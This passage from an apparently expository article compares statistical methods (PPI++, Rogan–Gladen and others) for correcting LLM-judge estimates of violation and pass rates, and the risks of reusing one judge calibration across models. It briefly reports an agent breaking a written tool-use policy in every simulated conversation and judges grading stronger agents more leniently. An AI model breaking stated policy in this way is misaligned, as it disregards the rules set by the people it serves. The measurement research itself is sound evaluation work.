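In the example, people and the judge agree that 18% of the trusted responses are violations, so C is 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.12. V(judge) is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. Dividing C by V(judge) gives 0.571, and multiplying that by 9,600/10,000 gives a weight of 0.55. The estimate is 20% + 0.55 × 3 points, or about 21.6%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

At the best weight, the variance simplifies to

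variance = V(human)/m × (1 − r² × n/(n + m)),

where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, here 0.65. A judge whose verdicts had no correlation with the human labels would get a weight of zero, and the estimate would rely on the human labels alone.

### Averaging the chance of a violation given each verdict

Another approach asks how likely a response is to be a violation once the judge has given its verdict. In the trusted sample, 72 of the 120 flagged responses are violations, or 60%, and so are 8 of the 280 cleared ones, or 2.9%. Across all 10,000 responses, the judge flags 3,288 and clears 6,712. The expected number of violations is therefore

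0.60 × 3,288 + 0.029 × 6,712 ≈ 2,165,

a rate of 21.6%, the same as with PPI++.

Chen, Lu and colleagues show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is the efficient estimator, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance without further information or assumptions. It is efficient because it replaces each verdict with the rate of violations among items in the trusted sample that received the same verdict. Ordinary PPI in effect treats a flag as a certain violation and a clearance as a certain non-violation, and then corrects the average.

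The two methods match because a yes-or-no verdict has only two values, so one weight is enough to describe how the human label depends on it. The chance of a violation is 2.9% for a cleared response and 60% for a flagged one, and a straight line passes through any two points. The slope of that line is 0.60 − 0.029, or 0.571, which is the ratio C / V(judge) from PPI++.

This no longer holds when the judge gives scores with three or more levels. The chance of a violation might hardly change between scores of 1 and 3 and then jump at 4, and a single weight can't capture that pattern. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted responses into three groups whose true average scores were unevenly spaced. All the corrections kept their intended coverage, but estimating a separate average for each group gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

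The approach also suits a trusted sample drawn separately from the items the judge flagged and the items it cleared, because it weights the two groups by their true sizes. Ordinary PPI and PPI++ would need extra weights for such a sample.

Another option is maximum likelihood, which finds the violation rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed counts most probable. For yes-or-no labels, it also gives 21.6% here.

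### Why the answers differ

The judge flags 30% of responses in the trusted sample and 33% elsewhere. Each estimate based on the trusted sample equals the human rate of 20% plus some multiple of this 3-point gap. Even Rogan–Gladen has this form, because it returns exactly 20% when the judge's rate is 30%, as in the trusted sample, and adds 1/J, or 1.33, points for each additional point in the judge's rate.

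| Method | Weight on the 3-point gap | Estimate | Standard error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | 0.55 | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| PPI | 1 | 23% | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 24% | 2.4 |

The right weight depends on what caused the gap. In the example, the trusted sample is random, so it contains too few flagged responses by chance. A gap of 3 points is unremarkable because its standard error is 2.3 points. In every 100 sampled responses, replacing 3 cleared ones with flagged ones would add an expected 3 × 0.571, or 1.7, violations. PPI++ adds slightly less because the 400 trusted responses are part of the 10,000.

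The Rogan–Gladen estimator treats the gap as a real difference in the violation rate. A judge with a J of 0.75 raises only 3 more flags for every 4 additional violations, so the estimator adds 4 points. This correction would be right if the other responses contained more violations than the trusted sample, but here it mostly magnifies a difference due to chance.

As λ increases from zero, the variance falls until λ reaches its best value of 0.55, then rises. At 1.10, twice the best value, the variance is the same as with the human labels alone. PPI's weight of 1 is just below 1.10, so its variance is slightly lower than that of the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1.33 is above 1.10, so its variance is higher.

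The same reasoning ranks the three methods in general. The best weight can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities multiplied by a fraction. Rogan–Gladen's weight can't be below 1, because J is at most 1. PPI's weight of 1 therefore lies between them, so in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, which is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove this ordering and show that PPI ties with Rogan–Gladen only when the judge is perfect.

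Whether Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the human labels alone depends on the judge and the true rate. With many more verdicts than labels, it is more precise only if r² is above one half, and in the example r² is 0.43. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, this matches a condition that Lee and colleagues prove. Such a judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise, and even then the true rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, the true rate has to be between 17% and 83%.

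The next table shows each method's standard error for a few judges, divided by the standard error from the human labels alone. It assumes unlimited judge verdicts.

| Judge and true rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity and specificity 95%, true rate 50% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 85%, true rate 20% | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98%, true rate 1% | 1.63 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
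| Sensitivity and specificity 60%, true rate 50% | 4.90 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the judge is excellent and the property is common, but it matters a great deal when violations are rare, even if the judge is good. At a true rate of 1%, most flags are false alarms, so the best weight for the judge's labels is only about 0.31. PPI and Rogan–Gladen give the judge far too much weight, which makes their estimates less precise than using the human labels alone.

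### Simulations and a test on real votes

Chen and colleagues checked the theory in finite samples by simulating sets of 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%, and generated 1,000 datasets for each combination.

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, all the corrections had close to their intended coverage, though Rogan–Gladen's intervals tended to be too wide when labels were few. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were nearly identical and usually 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator. Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased with 20 labels. A sample that small may contain about three positives,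 so the estimated sensitivity can easily be wrong by 30 percentage points.

These simulations are unfavorable to Rogan–Gladen because none of the judges was more than 80% accurate on either class. When verdicts are plentiful, Rogan–Gladen's standard error is about 1/r times that of PPI++, which is only 11% larger in the table's best case.

Chen and colleagues then used the Chatbot Arena votes mentioned earlier, in which people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models as the trusted sample, let GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge all the comparisons, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Averaged over the splits, the 90% intervals had these widths, where 1 would cover every possible win rate:

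| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were of little use because they covered most of the possible range. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so dividing by it greatly magnified chance errors. Lee and colleagues applied the same estimator to older Chatbot Arena data and got intervals only 0.18 to 0.27 wide, even though theirs were 95% intervals. These contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. The estimator can therefore be useful on this kind of task, depending on the judge and the number of labels.

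PPI++ was clearly the best correction in Chen and colleagues' test, but it may not have been better than using the human votes alone. By the usual formula, a 90% interval from only the 41 to 49 human votes would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. In the comparison with Qwen3-235B, neither judge's verdicts could have helped much, because their correlation with the human votes was only about 0.14.

### When PPI++ has too few labels

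In theory, PPI++ can't do worse than the human labels alone, since it can always give the judge a weight of zero. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, in *PPI++*, call it "essentially never worse" than the human labels alone or ordinary PPI. But this guarantee applies to large samples. The evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the human-labeled sample, and a poor estimate adds noise.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the benefit outweighs this noise when the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is at least 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.14 for 50 and 0.05 for 400. Yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide. The judges in the Qwen3 comparison were close to the threshold, while the judge in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.65,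 is far above it.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone when labels are scarce. They explain that the best weight is essentially the slope of an ordinary regression line that predicts human labels from verdicts, and that a slope fitted to a few points is unreliable. They propose two versions of PPI that use more robust regression to make the slope less variable.

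Rare violations make the problem worse, because when a random sample contains only a few positives, one more or one fewer correct flag changes the weight considerably. An evaluator would then do better to sample by the judge's verdict and use the estimate based on each verdict than to rely on the large-sample formulas.

### When the trusted sample has a different true rate

So far, the trusted sample has been drawn at random from the responses under study. Lee and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic. Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may collect a trusted sample once and keep using it as new batches of responses arrive. They may also deliberately include extra violations to measure the judge's sensitivity. Either way, the true rate in the trusted sample can differ from that of the responses under study.

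Rogan–Gladen stays nearly unbiased in this situation, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. It uses the trusted sample only to measure those two rates, which don't depend on how many violations the sample contains. PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator do depend on that number, as does the judge's precision.

If the true violation rate differs by 1 point between the trusted sample and the other responses, the judge's rate differs by J points. An estimator with weight λ therefore recovers a share λ × J of the difference, and the rest is bias. With the weights from the worked example, the share recovered is 100% for Rogan–Gladen, 75% for PPI and 41% for PPI++. If the trusted sample still has a violation rate of 20% but the true rate in the other responses is 30%, the judge would flag 37.5% of the other responses. On average, Rogan–Gladen would then give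 30%, PPI 27.5% and PPI++ about 24%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, keeping the true pass rate at 50% while varying the trusted sample's pass rate from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed close to the true rate throughout, while the other estimates moved towards the trusted sample's rate. When that sample's rate is 25%, the formulas imply an average estimate of 40% for PPI and about 32% for an estimator based on the chance of a pass given each verdict.

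Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed both the advantage and its drawback. Using human preferences from Chatbot Arena, they compared Rogan–Gladen with their own correction, which uses human labels to learn how the judge's numerical score relates to the true label. The true rate in the test set was about 51%. When they changed the rate in the trusted sample to 30% or 70%, their own method was wrong by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Because the result favours a rival method, it is fairly strong evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim.

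When the two rates matched, Rogan–Gladen's typical error was 3.2 points, against 0.9 for Landesberg and Narayan's method. Some of that difference comes from the judge's numerical scores, which contain information that a yes-or-no verdict lacks, so the result doesn't measure the gap between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++. As a rough estimate, if the bias grows in proportion to the mismatch, as Landesberg and Narayan found, Rogan–Gladen would become more accurate than their method once the rates differed by about 5 points.

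Rogan–Gladen's robustness depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is often the shakier assumption. In the example where the judge flagged 37.5% of the other responses, the true violation rate could still be 20% if the false-alarm rate had risen from 15% to about 24%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30% because the counts would be the same, but that would be 10 points too high, and the human labels alone would be right. Telling these two situations apart requires human labels on some of the new responses. Using a trusted sample from one model to correct another model's rate carries the same risk.

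How the evaluator drew the sample should therefore decide the method. If the sample was drawn at random from the responses under study, a gap between the judge's two rates is due to chance, and PPI++ or the efficient estimator makes the best use of that gap. If the evaluator sampled by the judge's verdict, weighting the groups corrects for it. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the sample has an artificial mix of positives and negatives but the responses within each class are representative. In a summary of their ICML 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues likewise describe methods like PPI++ as "often, though not always" more reliable.

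### Using known limits on the judge's errors

PPI++ makes the best possible use of the labels and verdicts, but an evaluator may also know something about the judge from earlier tests. That knowledge can help a great deal, since uncertainty about the judge's error rates caused most of Rogan–Gladen's variance in the worked example.

In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator set lower and upper limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The method then looks for the violation rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best fit all the counts, keeping the last two within those limits.

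In the worked example, maximum likelihood without limits attributes the 3-point gap partly to a higher violation rate and partly to an unrepresentative estimate of the judge's errors. It raises the violation rate from 20% to 21.6% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to about 17%. If extensive earlier testing had shown that the false-alarm rate could not exceed 15%, the extra flags could no longer be attributed to a higher false-alarm rate, and the estimated violation rate would rise to about 23%. Limits that included 17% would not have changed the estimate.

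Shen and colleagues compared the method with PPI++ on simulated data and on sets of online comments and chatbot responses. In one test, a small language model classified comments as toxic or not, and a larger one judged whether each classification was wrong. They then estimated the small model's error rate from 50 human labels and the larger model's 10,000 verdicts. Maximum likelihood without limits performed about as well as PPI++, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. Adding correct limits made the estimates much less variable without noticeable bias. In simulations, the limits helped most when they were tight, when human labels were few or when the judge was poor.

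Shen and colleagues found that using the limits during the estimation was more accurate than computing the ordinary PPI++ estimate and then moving it into the range of error rates that the limits allowed.

Shen and colleagues took the limits from a different set of comments labelled by the same classifier and judge. On those comments, the judge's sensitivity was 94.8% and its false-alarm rate was 6.3%, close to the 93.9% and 5.3% on the comments under study. The method again had the smallest error of the practical methods they tested. This was an easy case, because the classifier, the judge and the kind of text were all nearly the same.

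Wrong limits can make the method less accurate than PPI++. In simulations with limits centred on the wrong error rates, a tight range could increase bias more than it reduced variance, while a range three times as wide was more robust but less precise. Even the wide range could be too narrow for safety judges. The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was about 40 points higher in Gao's comparison than in Wan and colleagues' study. An evaluator who took limits from Gao's comparison to analyse responses like those in Wan and colleagues' study would exclude the correct answer, and would not discover the mistake by adding more judge verdicts.

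## Can one trusted sample serve several models?

Developers release new models every few weeks, and having people label each one's responses is expensive. An evaluator could instead measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a model whose responses people have already labelled, and use those two figures to correct the estimated rate for every later model. This is called a shared correction, whereas a model-specific correction uses human labels on responses from the model being evaluated.

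Rogan–Gladen suits sharing one trusted sample across models because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, whereas PPI++ normally needs labels for the outputs of the model under test. Fiedler shows that PPI++ stays unbiased with another model's labels only if its weight is set to 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and that this weight turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

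### What sharing assumes

A shared correction works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on which model wrote the response. Landesberg and Narayan call this confusion-matrix stability. Lee and colleagues consider it a realistic assumption, because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. But the judge's error rates can still change, because each new model produces different responses.

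There is good evidence that a judge's error rates vary with the model being judged. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 models and found that specificity fell substantially as the models got stronger, while sensitivity stayed high. Weak models often make mistakes that are easy to reject, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in advanced mathematics. Safety judges' error rates also vary between models.

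Suppose an evaluator measures the judge on an old model and uses the results to correct a new model whose true rate is θ. The bias is

bias = [θ × change in sensitivity + (1 − θ) × change in false-alarm rate] / J,

where each change is the new model's figure minus the old one's, and J is the judge's Youden's J on the old model. The expression in brackets is how far the changed error rates move the judge-only rate. Dividing by J then magnifies it.

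For example, suppose both models have a true violation rate of 20%, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 15% on the old model and 20% on the new one. The judge-only rate rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The shared correction divides this rise by J, so the resulting bias is 5.3 points if J is 0.75 and 13.3 points if J is 0.30.

Comparisons between models are more fragile. When both models get the same correction, the false-alarm rate cancels out and the formula becomes

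corrected gap = judge-only gap / J.

A shared correction cannot change which model is ahead. If the judge's labels put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead. It also widens the confidence interval for the difference by about the same factor, so an interval that wrongly excludes zero will usually still exclude it.

Whether the correction helps depends on the size of the true gap. Suppose J is 0.6 and one model is truly 10 points better than the other. Dividing the judge-only gap by 0.6 brings the estimate closer to the truth if that gap is between 0 and 7.5 points, and moves it further away otherwise. If the two models are truly tied, any judge-only gap is an error, and the correction makes it two-thirds larger.

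### Fiedler's simulations and case study

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. One set of simulations varied the judge's overall quality while keeping J 0.05 higher for the better model. Even at moderate values of J, intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap too rarely, and at low values their coverage was much worse. In a second set, Fiedler held J at 0.3 for the weaker model and gradually raised it for the better one. Once the two values differed by 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected comparison. PPI++ with labels for each model stayed close to its intended coverage throughout.

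The case study used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. One-third of the questions formed the trusted sample, and the rest were the test set.

For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen, treating Qwen as an existing model and Gemma as a new one. PPI++ had the same total number of labels, split equally between the models. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

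| Subject and judge | True gap | Judge-only | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++, labels for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

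In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong ranking look much more decisive. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it could barely tell Gemma's correct responses from incorrect ones. The shared correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true figure was 77%. By the bias formula, the mismatch in error rates explains about 46 points of that 53-point error.

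Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the lead by about 10 points, and its interval with Mistral Large as the judge excluded the true gap. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimate. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so the PPI++ estimates for both judges rely on the same trusted sample, which may by chance have contained questions that suited Gemma.

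In maths, the models were almost exactly tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead with either judge. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were even closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. An evaluator could not have detected the false lead from these figures.

Fiedler's results for law show that the judge-only gap between two models can also be correct by luck. Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. These errors nearly cancelled, leaving a judge-only gap of 2.5 points, against a true gap of 2.6. Dividing by a low J then raised the estimated gap to 12.6 points.

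### What the diagnostics can and can't detect

Fiedler recommends two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. J should be high enough to give stable estimates, and the difference in J between the models should be small relative to its uncertainty. The accompanying checklist asks authors to

- say whether the results are corrected, and with which estimator;
- treat the estimate of a single rate and the comparison of two models as separate tasks;
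- say whether the models share calibration labels, and how many labels there are;
- give confidence intervals, explain which sources of randomness they cover, and keep paired questions together when resampling;
- report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals;
- report the difference in J between compared models, with an interval;
- weaken the claim when these figures look bad, instead of choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

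Fiedler describes J and the difference in J as warning signals and sets no pass mark for either. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that there is no mismatch. In maths, with 430 questions in the trusted sample, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so the mismatch could be very large.

The difference in J can also miss a judge's leniency towards one model. Such leniency may raise the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by 5 points each for that model. J stays the same, but the judge-only rate rises by 5 points, and with a J of 0.5 the shared correction is off by 10 points.

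Something close to this happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, and it accepted slightly more of Gemma's right answers. These differences partly offset each other, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. But the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem. The same is true of Mistral Large's sensitivity in maths.

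A more basic difficulty is that these checks need human labels for both models' outputs, which sharing is meant to avoid. Fiedler accepts that part of the saving therefore can't be achieved in many settings. Sharing is easier to justify for later evaluations of the same models with the same judge, once a first round of labels has shown that the error rates are stable.

### Successive versions of coding agents

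People would most often use a shared correction to compare a new version of a system with the one it replaces. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, where coding agents fix real software issues and automated tests determine whether each fix works. Three judges graded 20 pairs of versions on 250 issues. Li then corrected each new version's pass rate using the judges' error rates on the old version.

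The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges had little ability to tell good fixes from bad ones, with median J values between 0.19 and 0.38. Their leniency also varied by agent. GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of an agent's failed fixes, and all three judges tended to accept a larger share of failed fixes from stronger agents, even on the same issues.

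Some of the added error came from dividing chance error by a small J. When Li simulated judges whose error rates didn't depend on the agent, the correction made the average error about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. In the real data it became 5.2 times as large, so differences in error rates between agents were evidently the bigger problem. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it finished grading. On the part it completed, the correction raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

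Another of Li's tests shows how a model's habits can change a judge's error rates. In simulated retail customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's according to the reference labels, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less. The reference label depended only on the final state of the database, so it didn't count these violations, while the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. Labels from GPT-4o's conversations could not have corrected for Claude's habit, because GPT-4o mostly lacked it. Before any correction, the benchmark's designers would have to decide whether breaking the rule counts as a failure.

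### The case for sharing

The most encouraging result for sharing a trusted sample comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the National University of Singapore. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid. Most of the models, as judges, accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

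Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. The usual formula for the expected judge-only rate then gives one equation for each pairing of a judge with a model. This makes 196 equations with 42 unknowns: 14 true rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities. They used optimization to find the values that best fit all the observed rates while staying close to the values measured from human labels.

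Without any labelled models, the method's largest error was 15.8 points. With one, it was about as accurate as the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges did. With five, the error was 1.2 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, calls this the maximum absolute error, but fitting on five of the six models left only one to test, so the figure is the average error over six such tests.

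The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because five of the six true rates were between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's rate as the median of the other five, without using the judges, would have been wrong by only 1.8 points on average. But that guess would have missed the weakest model's rate by 6.6 points, and Jain and colleagues report that their method's worst result with five labelled models still beat the best voting rule. Having 14 judges probably helped too, since one judge's leniency towards a particular model then has less effect on the joint estimate.

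Labelling five of the models took about 200 person-hours, so the method could save roughly 40 person-hours of labelling for each new model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates may vary with the difficulty of the problem and the model that wrote the feedback, and they leave tests on other tasks to future work.

Evidence from AI agents is mixed. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) used labels from other web agents to adjust two automatic evaluators. In all eight tests on agents whose labels were not used to fit it, the adjustment improved predictions of whether individual attempts had succeeded. On the same benchmark, AgentRewardBench, however, Li found that sharing error rates between agents increased the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Both results can be true because predictions can improve on average and still favour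 one agent over another. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, found that the apparent gains from recalibrating a judge did not carry over to new data.

### Labelling a little of each new model

An evaluator can keep the old trusted sample and add a small random sample from each new model. The small sample is more useful for correcting the new model's rate than for showing that the models can safely share the old sample. Suppose people label 100 of the new model's responses and disagree with the judge on 14% of them, as in the earlier worked example. The estimate of the judge's average error would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a 7-point shift in that error between models could easily go unnoticed. With a J of 0.75, that shift would bias the shared correction by more than 9 points.

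The same 100 labels could go directly into PPI++, and the old labels could be used only to choose the weight on the judge's verdicts. If that weight suited the new model poorly, the estimate would be less precise but not biased. Using the old labels also avoids estimating the weight from very few new ones.

### Separate error rates for different kinds of response

If a judge's error rates change because new models write differently, measuring them separately for each kind of response may help. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 10% of short wrong answers and 40% of long wrong answers. Three-quarters of the old model's wrong answers were short, so the judge's overall false-alarm rate was 17.5%. A new model writes more long answers:

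| New model's responses | Number | Truly correct | Accepted by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 400 | 300 | 295 |
| Long | 600 | 300 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |

Sharing the overall error rates gives a pass rate of (70 − 17.5) / 77.5, or about 68%. Correcting each group separately gives 75% for short answers and 50% for long ones, which combine to the true rate of 60%. But correcting by length works only if length accounts for the whole change. If the new model's wrong answers are also more convincing than the old model's wrong answers of the same length, some bias remains.

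Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, develop this idea for rankings. Their method uses older models with human comparisons to estimate how strongly each judge responds to differences in human preference and how features such as length and formatting bias the judge. It then uses only judges' comparisons to place a new model in the human ranking. On Chatbot Arena, it estimated models' scores and ranks more accurately than the competing methods.

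The method assumes that each judge evaluates the new model as it evaluated the old ones, after accounting for the measured features. The new model's responses also have to resemble those in the older data. Zhou and colleagues' result is a position in a preference ranking, so it can't replace a pass or violation rate.

### Comparing models on the same items

To compare two models, people can label both models' responses to the same randomly chosen tasks. Models tend to pass and fail many of the same tasks, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference between their pass rates. If both models pass about half the tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Li found for coding agents, 80 shared tasks give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points for that difference. A separate set of 80 tasks for each model would give 7.9 points.

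PPI++ can then correct the gap directly:

estimated gap = human gap on the labelled tasks + λ × (judge's gap on the other tasks − judge's gap on the labelled tasks).

Because the labels cover both models, the judge's error rates don't have to be the same for each. In Li's simulated checks of 80 coding tasks, intervals from a paired PPI++ correction contained the reference gap about 94% of the time, while intervals from the judges alone contained it in 80% of comparisons.

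## How much human labelling does a judge save?

A judge that costs a thousandth as much as a person can still reduce the number of human labels needed by less than half. Every correction described so far needs some human labels, and once the judge has given thousands of verdicts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from those labels. The saving therefore depends more on how well the verdicts predict the human labels than on how cheap the verdicts are.

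### What a label costs

In Dev and colleagues' study, administrative assistants took about five hours each to grade 47 essays, and research assistants took about four hours each to grade 48 biology answers, all at $60 an hour. Dev and colleagues also calculated what the same hours would cost on Prolific, at the platform's recommended rate of $12 an hour plus a 33.3% fee for academic users.

OpenAI charges for judge calls by the token, a word fragment that a language model reads (input) or writes (output). GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much, and GPT-6 Luna a hundredth. The judge prices in this table assume 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call.

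| Labeller | Cost per label |
| --- | --- |
| RAND staff, essays | $6.38 |
| RAND staff, biology answers | $5.00 |
| Crowd worker, essays | $1.70 |
| Crowd worker, biology answers | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.006 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0003 |

A judge that reasons at length before answering costs more. A call to GPT-6 Astra with 2,000 tokens of output would cost 12 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists half price for calls sent in batches, and OpenAI's rate card for business customers of ChatGPT lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

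The crowd prices are probably underestimates, because they assume that crowd workers are as fast as RAND's staff and that every label is usable. The pronoun study described earlier paid 41 workers and kept the answers of 18. At that rate of loss, a usable essay label would cost about $3.90, and a majority vote of three would cost nearly $12, which is more than a single label from RAND's staff costs.

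Expert labels can cost far more, mostly because they take longer. In EuroExec, each question took around five hours and had six long answers, so an expert may have spent up to 50 minutes on each answer. At an assumed $100 an hour, each answer would cost up to $83 per expert, and the benchmark used two experts per answer.

Some of the work doesn't depend on the number of labels. Someone has to write the rubric whether people or a judge will apply it. A judge also needs labelled examples for tuning its prompt, a check against human labels, and another check when the judge or the policy changes. *BenGER* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, describes collecting 180 human reviews of 45 solutions as part of its human evaluation. Three reviewers graded each solution blind, and the person who had written the task also graded it, but not blind. The paper used only the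 135 blind reviews to measure agreement. At half an hour each, the 180 reviews would take 90 hours.

Human labels collected to check a judge can also correct its estimated rate at no extra cost, if they cover a random sample of the responses under study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) criticizes the common practice of using expert ratings to show that a judge agrees with people and then reporting only the judge's ratings.

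### What a human label is worth with a judge

With m human labels and unlimited verdicts, the earlier formula for the variance of PPI++ at its best weight becomes

variance = V(human) × (1 − ρ²) / m,

where V(human) is the variance of a single human label and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the reference labels. Human labels alone would need m / (1 − ρ²) responses to get the same variance. This number is the effective sample size, so the judge multiplies the value of each human label by 1 / (1 − ρ²).

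For yes-or-no labels, the correlation follows from the judge's error rates and the true rate:

ρ² = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × J² / [f × (1 − f)],

where J is Youden's J and f is the judge-only rate. Here are the results for two of the judges from earlier examples:

| | Common violations | Rare violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 20% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.98 |
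| Judge-only rate | 30% | 2.9% |
| ρ² | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Value of each human label | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| Human labels that do the work of 1,000 | 571 | 726 |

The judge in the right-hand column makes far fewer mistakes than the other judge, but most of its flags are false alarms, so it saves only 27% of the human labels, while the other saves 43%.

Reducing this judge's false alarms would help more than catching more violations. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the value of each human label from 1.38 to about 5.2, while catching every violation would raise it only to 1.49.

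The counts from Wan and colleagues' red-teaming comparison give the same figures for real evaluators.

| Evaluator | ρ² | Effective sample size of 1,000 human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.63 | 2,720 |
| Refusal phrases | 0.49 | 1,970 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.04 | 1,040 |

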